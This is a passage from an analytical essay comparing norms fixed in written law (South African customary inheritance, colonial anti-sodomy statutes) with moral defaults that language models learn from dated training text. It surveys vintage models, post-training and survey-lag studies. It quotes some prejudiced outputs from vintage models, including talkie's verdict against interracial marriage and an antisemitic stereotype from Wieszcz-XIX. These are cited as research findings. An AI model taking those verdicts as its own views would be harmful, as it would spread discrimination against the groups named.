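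Justice Sandile Ngcobo dissented and would have developed the customary rule so that women could inherit too. He listed three ways for a judge to establish a custom: accept it as common knowledge, hear expert witnesses, or consult textbooks and earlier cases. Common knowledge works only for customs that nobody disputes. Textbooks and earlier cases are the easiest to use, but they record the outdated version. That leaves expert witnesses, but Ngcobo noted that nobody in the cases before the court had tried to find out what the living law was.

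Even good witnesses would not have fully solved the problem. If half the widows in a district keep the land and half lose it, a judge has to decide whether the custom is changing or some families are breaking it. Any answer also becomes a precedent, which can go out of date in the same way. Langa, aware of this, described the order as an interim measure and stressed that families could still agree to divide an estate differently.

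The law professor van Niekerk argues that abolishing a rule so central to customary law would remain theoretical and would widen the gap between official and living law. This is partly right, because a court order changes little for a family that never goes to court. But the order mattered to Nontupheko Bhe, who did go to court and whose daughters would probably have lost their home under the old rule.

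### The colonial laws against sodomy

Britain also gave its colonies written rules that did not come from local custom. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code of 1860 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life imprisonment. Colonial officials used this code and the Queensland code of 1899 as models across Asia and Africa. England and Wales legalised sex between men in 1967, after many of the colonies had become independent, so the change did not reach them. Bangladesh, Pakistan and Myanmar still have Section 377 in its original form.

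Han and O'Mahoney (2014), in *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality*, tested the connection on data from 185 countries. Almost 70% of states whose legal systems came from Britain had laws against homosexual conduct in 2010, compared with about 24% of other states. The gap grew when they controlled for religion, wealth, inequality, democracy and other differences. For an otherwise average country, British legal origin raised the estimated probability of such a law from 4% to almost 80%. In one dataset, which left out settler colonies such as Australia, 27 of the 30 former colonies with these laws had been British.

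They found no good evidence that former British colonies are slower to repeal the laws. Former British colonies that had repealed them took about 75 years from independence on average, compared with 94 for former Spanish colonies and 29 for French ones. Counted from 1945 instead, the British and Spanish averages were 48 and 47 years. But these averages leave out every country that still had its law in 2010, so a country that became independent in 1965 and never repealed its law does not raise the average. Former British colonies were the largest group left out, so the figures can't rule out that they are slower.

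India and Singapore needed several attempts to decriminalise gay sex. The Delhi High Court ruled in 2009 that Section 377 could not apply to consenting adults in private. India's Supreme Court reversed this in 2013 and left the question to Parliament, then overruled its own decision in *Navtej Singh Johar v Union of India* in 2018. Singapore's Parliament removed its version of Section 377 in 2007 but kept Section 377A, a 1938 provision against "gross indecency" between men, which the government promised not to enforce. Parliament repealed Section 377A in 2022 and at the same time amended the constitution to protect the definition of marriage as between a man and a woman from legal challenge.

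Outright International's *Global Map* shows that 65 members of the United Nations still had laws against consensual same-sex acts in January 2026, and that 48 of those had laws with colonial origins or influences. ILGA World's *Pride Month* also counted 65 in June. On 10 November the Privy Council in London, Trinidad and Tobago's final court of appeal, overturned that country's law after a challenge by Jason Jones (The Straits Times, *UK court overturns Trinidad and Tobago law criminalising homosexual sex*, 2026). That leaves 64 if no other country has changed its law since June.

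### Is it the text or local politics?

One objection is that these laws survive because local politicians and voters want them, whoever wrote them first. A good deal of evidence supports this. Seventeen of the 65 states on Outright International's list have laws without colonial origins. Burkina Faso, a former French colony, passed its first such law in 2025. Some governments have also made inherited laws harsher. Uganda introduced the death penalty for some offences in 2023, and Eritrea raised its maximum sentence from three years to seven.

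Even the Trinidadian law was not purely colonial. Trinidad's Parliament replaced the colonial statute with a new act in 1986, 24 years after independence, and kept the ban, although CP24's *A gay sex ban is overturned in Trinidad and Tobago* (2026) describes it as a colonial-era law more than a century old.

Local politics cannot easily explain, however, why the laws are so concentrated in former British colonies or why their details differ. Ghana's colonial code followed a British jurist's draft for Jamaica, which distinguished consensual from non-consensual acts. O'Mahoney (2021), in *The Criminalization of Homosexuality in Colonial History*, reports that Ghana still made the distinction and had a maximum sentence of three years. Britain's other former African colonies with such laws had sentences of seven, ten or fourteen years, or life. Ghanaian opinion is unlikely to have matched the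 wording of a Victorian draft by coincidence. The difference may not last, since Ghana's Parliament has passed a much broader bill against LGBTQ people.

So the inherited text seems to explain the origin of many of the laws and much of their wording, while local politics explains more about whether countries keep, toughen or repeal them. The text still matters because keeping it takes no effort. A government that would never have introduced such a law may also be unwilling to risk losing votes by repealing it.

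### Exceptions, informants and the power to amend

When people follow a rule by habit, they make exceptions that are too well known to need listing, as did the Jews who picked bones from their fish and the African families who let a widow keep the land. If the written rule omits those exceptions, the same behaviour looks like a violation. Officials can restore an exception by not enforcing the rule, and Han and O'Mahoney note that many countries rarely or never apply their sodomy laws. But that protection is weak, and in 2010 a court in Malawi found a gay couple guilty under the country's code, which allowed up to 14 years in prison.

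The written version of a norm also depends on who supplies it. Jewish mothers taught their daughters how to keep a kosher kitchen, but scholars wrote the books on it. Chiefs and elders described African custom to officials, while the Indian code's drafters partly aimed to "correct" local customs. Reformers can also work without hearing from everyone they consult. In Bhe, South Africa's Constitutional Court replaced a customary rule without hearing from the National House of Traditional Leaders, which had not replied to its invitation to comment.

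A habit changes when enough people behave differently, but changing an official text takes someone with the authority to do it. South Africa's Law Reform Commission had first proposed new inheritance legislation more than six years before the Bhe judgment, and the minister still could not say when it would pass. Botswana removed its ban on gay sex from the statute book more than six years after its courts had struck it down. Similarly, users cannot amend the written principles that developers give AI models. Among Orthodox Jews, any respected scholar could publish a new reading of the old texts, and families could adopt it without waiting for a legislature. Their practice therefore changed within a generation, though the texts stayed the same.

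## The argument from transplanted communities to language models

A language model loses contact with the society that wrote its training text at the knowledge cutoff, and people then use it for months or years while that society changes. The argument that models will therefore end up with frozen norms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns moral norms from text that people wrote before its knowledge cutoff.
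2. Its weights do not change while people use it.
3. The society that wrote the text goes on changing.
4. So the model's moral defaults fall further behind that society every year.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021) raised this worry before ChatGPT existed and called it "value-lock". Its example was the Black Lives Matter movement. As the movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more quickly, and wrote and revised articles about earlier ones. A model trained before those edits would have learned the older account. Movements that the press ignored might not reach the training text at all.

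Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, warned that a model could lock in the norms of one community at one moment. They concluded that developers must keep updating a model with newer text unless they want it to represent a particular time. They also described a feedback loop in which people pick up a model's language and then write text that later models are trained on. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, noted that ideas of safe language may shift over time and wanted developers to anticipate changes in values. These papers gave warnings rather than measurements.

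### Training text has many dates

Language models pick up norms from their training text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained only on pre-modern Chinese works, which reproduces their views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. But most developers use text from many periods, so their models learn a mixture of norms rather than those of a single period.

C4, a widely used collection of web pages, comes from a crawl of April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) dates a random million of its pages by when the Internet Archive first recorded them. About 92% came from 2011 to 2019, and a smaller share was ten to twenty years old at the time of the crawl. These dates show when a page went online, which may be long after the text was written, so a Victorian novel posted in 2015 counts as a text from 2015.

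Newer collections also contain a lot of old text. For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which versions each model predicted best. One model, RedPajama, was trained on text that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it predicted the 2019 versions best. Recent web crawls still held old copies of the articles, and the software that removes duplicates had missed many that were nearly identical.

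An invented example shows what a mixture does to a norm. Suppose approval of some practice rises by one point a year and stands at 60% at the cutoff. The training text comes from three dates, and the model's approval is the weighted average of what people thought at each:

| Age of the text at the cutoff | Weight | Approval when written | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.2 | 20% | 4 points |
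| 20 years | 0.3 | 40% | 12 points |
| 0 years | 0.5 | 60% | 30 points |

The average is 46%. The society passed that level 14 years before the cutoff, so the model starts 14 years behind. Three years later, approval in the society is 63% and the model is still at 46%, so the lag is 17 years, of which only three come from the fixed weights.

When opinion changes at a steady rate, the lag at the cutoff is simply the average age of the text:

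0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 14 years

The model's starting lag in years doesn't depend on the speed of change. If approval had risen by half a point a year, the model would start 7 points behind instead of 14, but still 14 years behind. The retention share is less useful for models. With the cutoff as the date of departure, it would be (63 − 46) / (63 − 60), or about 5.7, because the model was never at 60%.

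The invented text is probably older than most web text. If the 92% of C4 that dates from 2011 to 2019 were four years old on average and the rest were fifteen, the overall average would be just under five years. Books and old writing republished on new pages would raise that average.

The example also assumes that a model's default varies smoothly with its text. Weidinger and colleagues note that software often picks the most probable next word at every step, which can make the most common view the only one the model expresses. In the example, 54% of the mixture expresses disapproval, so a model that always gave the majority view would express disapproval too, although most people in the society had approved for the past ten years. With a cutoff five years later, approval in the mixture would be 51%, and such a model would express approval. A small change in the text can therefore make a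 model's default seem to jump forward by many years.

A model that can learn which parts of its training text are out of date might not average that text at all. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this with verb tenses. After the words "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and for a future year it should predict "is" or "will". The year in which the prediction switches is, in effect, the model's present. Across 13 models without post-training, that year was on average only ten months from the training cutoff. The OLMo 2 models had a 2023 cutoff, but their training text mentioned 2008 and 2010 most often. Their verb tenses followed the newest text much more closely than a simple average would suggest.

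Moral views are harder to date. Someone who wrote in 1995 that mothers should stay at home used the present tense, so the grammar doesn't show that the view is old. A model may have other clues, such as a date at the top of the page or a mention of a fax machine. If it uses them, the lag should be shorter than the average age of the text.

### Fixed weights and frequent replacements

The premise that weights do not change in use is largely correct. Companies update deployed models in separate phases, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. A company might collect feedback, train a new version on it, test that version and then release it. Most systems that use a model to carry out tasks also leave its weights unchanged, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to cost and complexity. The paper proposes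 storing what such a system learns in an external memory instead.

Researchers have tried for years to build models that learn continually. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that their methods are not robust enough for the leading models, but that they have strong incentives to improve them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two workarounds. Developers can mix new text with old, so that the model doesn't lose what it learned before, or add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model.

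New information in a conversation may correct what a model states without changing its habits. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models stated the new year in 94.6% of cases but changed their verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. The experiment does not show whether moral defaults would respond to new information more like the stated year or more like the tenses.

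The conclusion that models fall further behind every year fails for a different reason, which is that companies keep replacing them. Bender and Gebru thought even large corporations probably couldn't retrain models often enough to keep up with changing language, but newer models have followed quickly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024 with a stated cutoff of August 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The stated cutoff moved forward 17 months between releases that were less than 15 months apart.

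Suppose a company releases each model half a year after its cutoff and replaces it a year later. In the invented example, the lag would grow from 14.5 to 15.5 years, then fall back to 14.5 with the next model. A user who always had the newest model would see a roughly constant lag. The lag would keep growing only for people who kept an old model, or if the average age of the training text rose from one model to the next. That could happen if developers kept adding new pages without dropping old ones.

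### When the source society stalls or turns back

Models get worse at predicting text as it moves away from their own time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small models on single years of web text and tested them on other years. Errors grew steadily with the gap between the two years, and were larger on text newer than the training data than on older text. Some of this increase must come from new names, products and subjects, so a model can get worse at predicting new text while its norms remain current.

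A model cannot fall further behind a norm that has stopped changing, and if opinion reverses, the gap can close. A model that matched American opinion on the death penalty in 1971 would have been 31 points off in 1994 and would have matched it again in 2026, without any change to its weights.

Models may also slow change in the text that later models learn from. Thomas and colleagues ran software that detects AI-written text on two large web collections. The estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Such software makes mistakes, but the frequency of phrases that models overuse, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same trend. A web page written in 2026 by a model trained in 2022 has a new date but may contain norms from 2022 or earlier. With such pages in the training text, its average date would understate the age of its norms.

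### Developers choose the answers

The argument leaves out post-training, which can cancel the lag or reverse it. In the invented example, the lag at the cutoff would disappear if developers wrote sample answers that moved the model's approval from 46% to 60%. If they moved it to 70%, the model would start ten years ahead of the society and still be seven years ahead three years later. Developers may also train a model not to take sides, in which case it has no matched year.

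Experiments with open models, whose weights anyone can download, show how easily training can change which values a model favours. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas in which one option reflects, say, individualism and the other collectivism. Models given sample answers from only one side soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, topics left out of the training. This happened even when a model had previously favoured the other side. Further training also made it harder to get a model to express the opposite view when explicitly asked. Dierking and colleagues used one-sided examples to isolate the effect, whereas commercial developers combine many aims.

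In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on sample answers from both groups, changing each group's share in steps of ten percentage points. On the questions covered in training, a modest majority in the examples became a larger one in the models' answers. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction, but less. If no developer thought to cover a norm, a model may therefore stay closer to what it learned from the old text.

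Early post-training seems to shape a model's values most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that training on sample answers quickly set a model's positions. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed them little, because the two answers in a typical pair expressed such similar values.

Post-training does not stop moral defaults from ageing, because the sample answers and written principles it uses can also go out of date. If developers reuse examples from 2023 to train a model with a 2026 cutoff, the model may know about the events of 2026 but still give the moral answers of 2023.

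### How a model differs from an emigrant community

Models have no children to pick up newer norms, but developers train new models on answers from older ones, so an old default can persist in newer models. Liu and colleagues had models with known political and other leanings answer ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on 5,000 of those answers at a time. The smaller models took on some of the leanings, although the tasks contained no opinion questions. Bhatia and colleagues trained some of their models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. Those models gave more neutral answers on political topics, probably because GPT-3.5 had done so.

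A model also has no group identity to defend, so boundary marking does not apply. A company might give its model unusual values to set it apart from competitors, but that would be the company's decision and part of post-training.

Immigrants may change their views as they live and work among people who hold different ones. A popular model has millions of conversations with its users, who are the closest thing it has to a host society, but those conversations don't change its weights. They can affect only a later version, if the developer trains on them.

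A community also contains people who adopt a new norm early and people who never do, so its average can shift gradually. Copies of a model have the same weights. Their answers may differ by chance or because users phrase a question differently, but no copy adopts a norm before the others, and they all change together when the company replaces them. Replacement within a year or two is much faster than the cohort replacement that changes human societies.

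Lack of news is the explanation for old norms in human communities that applies best to language models. A model's weights cannot reflect anything people write after its training cutoff unless it is trained further. The distrust that kept many Japanese in Brazil from believing reports of Japan's defeat has no equivalent in models.

Founder effects also apply to language models, because the people who write online are not a representative sample of any society. Bender and Gebru point out that OpenAI chose the web pages used to train GPT-2, an early model, from links on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that at most 15% were women or girls. Filtering then excludes more people's writing. The filter used for C4 discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex,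 and so removed some pages by and for LGBTQ people.

Such founders can make a model look more or less dated than its text. If the writers in the invented example had always been eight percentage points more approving than the society, the mixture would average 54% and the model would seem only six years behind. On norms that women adopt before men, a shortage of women among the writers would make the model look more dated.

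The point about learning from text also applies to language models. Like a family that relies on books, a model may miss exceptions that nobody wrote down. But it learns from forum arguments and personal stories as well as rule books, so its training text will include many exceptions that a legal code leaves out.

Selective departure does not apply, since training a model removes nobody from the society. The theory that adults have settled views does not apply either. Dierking and colleagues reversed a model's leanings with a short course of training, so fixed weights resemble settled views only superficially. Liu and colleagues' results are a partial parallel. They took models that already leaned one way and trained them on balanced pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the leaning remained, but a second round of training on sample answers removed it.

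### Predictions that could prove the argument wrong

The argument makes four testable predictions. The first three concern models before post-training, because post-training could hide the effect of the text.

1. **A later cutoff should bring a later matched year.** If developers train a series of models in the same way on text up to successive years, the matched year should advance by about a year for each year of cutoff. Suitable models already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with twelve cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions other families of this kind. The prediction is wrong if the matched year stays put on norms where public opinion moved by tens of points.

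2. **Older text should mean a longer lag.** Two models could have the same cutoff but different mixtures. In the invented example, moving a tenth of the weight from the newest text to the oldest would add four years to the lag. If both models give the same moral defaults, the average age of the text does not determine the lag. They may be picking out recent norms as they do the right verb tense.

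3. **Errors should point towards the past.** Where a society has become more liberal, a model should be more conservative than current surveys, and where it has become more conservative, the model should be more liberal. A model that is too liberal in both cases, or too conservative in both, has a political slant rather than a lag. Unrepresentative writers would be a better explanation.

4. **After post-training, the date of the answers should matter more than the cutoff.** Researchers could train two copies of one model, one on sample answers that match public opinion in 2005 and the other on answers that match 2025. On the norms covered, the matched years should end up about 20 years apart. If both copies stay near the original model's matched year, developers have much less control over moral defaults than the experiments so far suggest.

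## Models trained only on old text

Researchers use the term "vintage language model" for a model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. Asking such a model moral questions is one way to find out how much a model's moral defaults depend on its training text.

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute for training one only on old text, because the modern model has already learned from later text. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, compares such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model failed to write in period style even when the prompt included examples of period prose. After further training on such prose, the model's imitations fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from genuine period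 prose.

### talkie and its modern twin

When talkie came out in April 2026, it was the largest vintage model its developers knew of. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on recent web pages.

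Ordinary post-training would have taught talkie modern facts and manners, so Levine and Radford's team took talkie's first sample answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals (one from 1859), letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To make talkie better at following instructions, they then had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and trained it towards the better ones. The last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

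*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Its developers were stricter about post-training, allowing each sample answer to use only words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each. According to the website daily.dev, the models have cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The researchers write that such models reproduce the moral judgements of their period more reliably than prompted modern models do, but their announcement gives no measurements.

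### Twelve moral questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral judgements with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They started from old survey questions so they could check some of talkie's answers against real opinion. Most of the questions came from Gallup polls of the 1930s to the 1960s, and the rest from the General Social Survey, which began in 1972.

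They dropped questions that depended on later events or that asked about something other than morals. A question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, for example, measures medical knowledge. Forty-one questions survived, and the researchers chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The topics were:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
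- sex before marriage, same-sex relations and marriage between people of different races
- the death penalty, and police permits for buying guns
- the physical punishment of children, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher

The researchers turned each question into the beginning of a sentence. In 1936 Gallup had asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version described the same woman "taking a paying job" and ended at "is", so the model had to complete it with a judgement. The researchers had to reword some of these openings. For example, talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as if it were about childbirth, so they added the word "deliberately".

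Each model completed the sentence with a one-word verdict and then gave a reason in at most twelve words. Because a model's answers vary by chance, the researchers repeated this 25 times per sentence and generally took the most common side as the model's position.

The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve topics. talkie answered that the death penalty for murder was "justifiable" because no punishment could be too harsh for such a terrible crime. It also answered that spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable" because "it prevents him from doing worse", and that marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

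The researchers chose contested topics, and within each subject in the General Social Survey they looked for the question on which opinion had moved furthest, so ten out of twelve does not estimate how often the models would disagree about morals in general. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of its first 300 answers. The researchers then allowed it only two positions, so some of the disagreements may be with views that GPT-5.5 would not have volunteered.

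The comparison was preparation for an experiment in which 240 people in the United States and Britain each talked with one of the models and guessed its verdicts. Those who talked with talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Those who talked with GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. The result shows that talkie can change people's picture of the past, but it does not show that the new picture is more accurate.

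The conversations also suggest that talkie's moral views are only partly old-fashioned. Participants asked it about women's rights, race and homosexuality, and often pointed out that its answers about particular groups contradicted its support for equality in general.

There is less evidence about the moral views of other vintage models. *Wieszcz-XIX* is a set of Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Its developers prompted two of them with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one produced an antisemitic stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented its figures, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province a few lines away. Given a neutral newspaper opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

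The phrase about Galicia came from a hostile debate and almost gave the models the standpoint to take, so the result is weak evidence about their moral defaults. It does show that the prejudice is easy to bring out.

### Are these the opinions of 1930?

Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's positions with the oldest available poll on each of the eight Gallup topics. The model took the same side as the majority on five.

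Matching five of the eight topics is a weak result, because coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time. The researchers also report the figure without abortion, since the 1962 poll asked about a particular case but the sentence given to talkie was general. That leaves five matches out of seven, which coin tosses would equal or beat 23% of the time.

The polls are also too late to test talkie directly. Gallup began polling in 1935, and its question about sex before marriage dates from 1969, 39 years after talkie's text ends. Opinion may have changed in between, so neither a match nor a mismatch with the 1969 poll would show whether talkie's answers reflect the opinion of 1930.

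Comparing only which side had the majority discards most of the information. A poll with 51% approval counts the same as one with 95%, so the comparison cannot match talkie to a particular year. On euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, talkie gave answers on both sides, and another 25 attempts might have produced a different majority. The researchers treat the comparison as evidence about talkie's "voice" rather than as a test against the opinion of its time.

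It is also unclear whether talkie should match 1930. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) points out that its training text ends in 1930 but was not all written that year. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises the slogan "an LM from 1930" for suggesting that users are talking with someone from the past. In the forum post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, talkie described itself as an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton. Such a man would have been 74 in 1930, though one answer proves little.

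A test of historical writing gives better evidence that talkie blends the decades it was trained on. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) poses 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Many specify a writer and a date, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922, and ask for an answer that would suit them. A separate program estimated each answer's date from its style. The post-trained talkie's answers seemed on average almost 13 years too recent, compared with four years for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. The researchers suggest that talkie leans towards the later decades because publishers produced more books then.

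GPT-6-Astra can imitate 1884 on request, just as a model can answer a question about what Greeks thought of dowries in 1960, so its better dating does not mean that its moral defaults are old. Recent models also tend to exaggerate what is unfamiliar about the past. They put too many "thees" and "thous" into the dialogue of nineteenth-century novels and can make the women too pious.

Even a model that kept the views of different decades separate would reflect the people who got into print. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from books in Harvard Library's collections. Underwood and colleagues deliberately searched for other voices, including women, a formerly enslaved man and authors published in Bombay and Tokyo, but still warn that published writing mostly records the experience of elites. This is a founder effect. If talkie's answers differ from the results of a Gallup poll, one reason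 may be that authors and editors never shared the public's view.

### Text from after the cutoff

Vintage models also pick up some newer text by accident. Levine and colleagues built a filter to find anachronistic documents, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The released version can also give some details about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

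To measure how common such leaks are, the TypewriterLM paper tested several vintage models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Another model checked whether each answer contained correct information that was not already in the question. The post-trained talkie passed for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For the version of TypewriterLM with the most post-training examples, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%.

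Two of TypewriterLM's leaks came from the way libraries date periodicals. A catalogue may list every volume under the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* started in 1789, so a volume that mentioned the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed a filter with a 1913 cutoff.

Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. An essay from the 1960s might argue that wives should have careers without mentioning any datable event, so a quiz about historical events would not reveal that a model had learned from it. *A Language Model from 1913* warns of this problem but does not measure it.

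Modern values can also enter talkie through its post-training, which used Claude as a judge. Levine's team accepts that a modern judge inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this stage, the smaller version answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. The team asked Claude to rate how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but a judge may still give offensive replies lower scores.

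*Time Machine Experiments* does not make clear whether its twelve verdicts come from talkie before or after this stage. One appendix says that the model used had been post-trained to follow instructions, while another says that it had not.

Leaked text and a modern judge would both tend to make talkie's answers more like GPT-5.5's, so they are unlikely to explain the main finding of ten disagreements. There is also no sign that talkie's developers wanted it to condemn interracial marriage. That verdict most plausibly comes from the old text, which supports the premise that a model takes its moral defaults from its training text when nothing corrects them. However, if researchers wanted to give talkie a matched year, leaked text and a modern judge could both make it look more modern than its training text.

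### What separates talkie from GPT-5.5

The two models differ in more than the age of their text. GPT-5.5 is much more capable, and OpenAI shaped its answers through its own post-training. talkie also learned from worse material, because all its text came from scanned paper. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

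Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with its modern twin instead. Underwood's team has done this for historical writing, using both models before post-training. For each question, they calculated which of several candidate answers each model assigned the highest probability. When filling a gap in an old text, talkie ranked the authentic answer first 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the twin. For longer passages, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%.

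The two models had the same architecture and amount of computation, so the large difference in what they treated as likely came from their training text. But the test mixes opinion with style, and the twin may have rejected some authentic passages only because they sounded old. Testing both models on the twelve moral sentences would be more informative. Even then, the training texts differ in more than date, because talkie learned from print, such as judges' writing, and its twin from the web, such as forum arguments.

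The Ranke-4B models could avoid that problem if their mix of sources stays similar across cutoffs. They would then be suitable for testing whether a later cutoff brings a later matched year. Opinion polls would help only with the last two or three models, since polling began in 1935.

None of these comparisons measures how fast a model like GPT-5.5 ages. talkie's training text ends almost a century ago, while people mostly use current models within a few years of their cutoffs, when public opinion on most questions has moved only a little. Post-training can hide or reverse such a small lag, and may even account for many of the ten disagreements. If talkie's twin, with no post-training, disagreed with talkie on only five of the twelve topics, newer text alone would not explain the other five disagreements well.

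## How far current models lag behind surveyed values

A model's represented values are those it attributes to a population, and its endorsed values are those it gives as its own moral default. For example, a model can correctly report that most people in a country think abortion is never justified, but decline to call abortion wrong when a user asks for its own judgement. Either set of values can be out of date while the other is current.

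The argument about frozen norms concerns the values a model endorses, but most of the evidence on current models concerns the values it represents other people as holding. These are easier to check, because researchers can compare a model's description of people in Brazil or Japan with what those people answered in a survey in a given year. No survey shows what a model's own judgement ought to be. An outdated description is some evidence that a model learned from old text, but developers can change the model's own answers in post-training without changing how it describes Brazilians.

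### Placing forty countries on a map

Daryani and colleagues asked four models to predict how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. The questions cover religion, national pride, respect for authority, abortion, homosexuality, happiness, trust, petitions, the qualities children should learn and the goals a country should pursue.

Each prompt described the population in one of three ways: as "a population of adults", as adults living in a named country, or as adults living in that country in the year of a particular survey. The model had to give a probability for every possible answer. On homosexuality, for example, it estimated how likely people were to choose each point on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers repeated each prompt ten times, averaged the results and placed them on the same map as the survey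 data. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression.

Given only a country's name, the models described its values fairly well. On average they placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their most recent survey position, while the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Without a country's name, the distance was 0.49 to 0.62. The models were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

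To date these descriptions, the researchers took each model's answer to a prompt that gave no year and found the survey closest to it. They call that survey's year the "implicit anchor". It is a rough version of the matched year, since it can only be a year when a survey took place. They left out four countries whose values had barely changed.

| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Share of real change captured |
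|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% |

The last column uses prompts that named a year and covers the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction. It gives the median distance a model's answers for those countries moved between their first and last surveys, as a share of the distance the countries actually moved.

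### Are the lags real?

The lags are measured from each country's latest survey, not from the present. For a country last surveyed in 2018, a seven-year lag means the model's answer resembles the country's values in 2011, 15 years before the study. The method makes some lag almost inevitable, so a lag alone doesn't show that a model is badly dated.

A lag measured this way can never be negative. If a model's description is more up to date than the latest survey, its lag counts as zero. If random error brings the description closer to an older survey, its lag may count as six or twelve years. Even a model with no bias towards older values would therefore have a positive average lag.

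Picking one survey at random for each country would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys, or roughly eight years, since most of the countries had three surveys and the rest had four. Claude's average lag was 0.97 surveys, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.25, which includes the 1.2 expected by chance. GPT-5.5's was 0.89, and the upper end of its interval was almost exactly the chance figure. Gemini and Qwen, at 0.67 and 0.69, did clearly better than chance.

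However, Claude's answers were closer to recent surveys than to older ones, so it was not guessing. They were on average 0.18 units from each of the two latest surveys, 0.23 from the one before those and 0.30 from the oldest. Claude seems to describe roughly the right period without matching any particular year. Many countries' values also change too slowly for its answers to be dated precisely. Japan, for example, moved about 0.15 units per decade, which is less than Claude's typical error.

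The direction of the errors is a better test of lag than the nearest survey. Almost every country in the sample had moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model with outdated information should rate countries as too traditional and too concerned with security. On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 rated countries as slightly too traditional, by about 0.05 units, though Claude's error was barely distinguishable from zero, while Qwen rated them as too secular.

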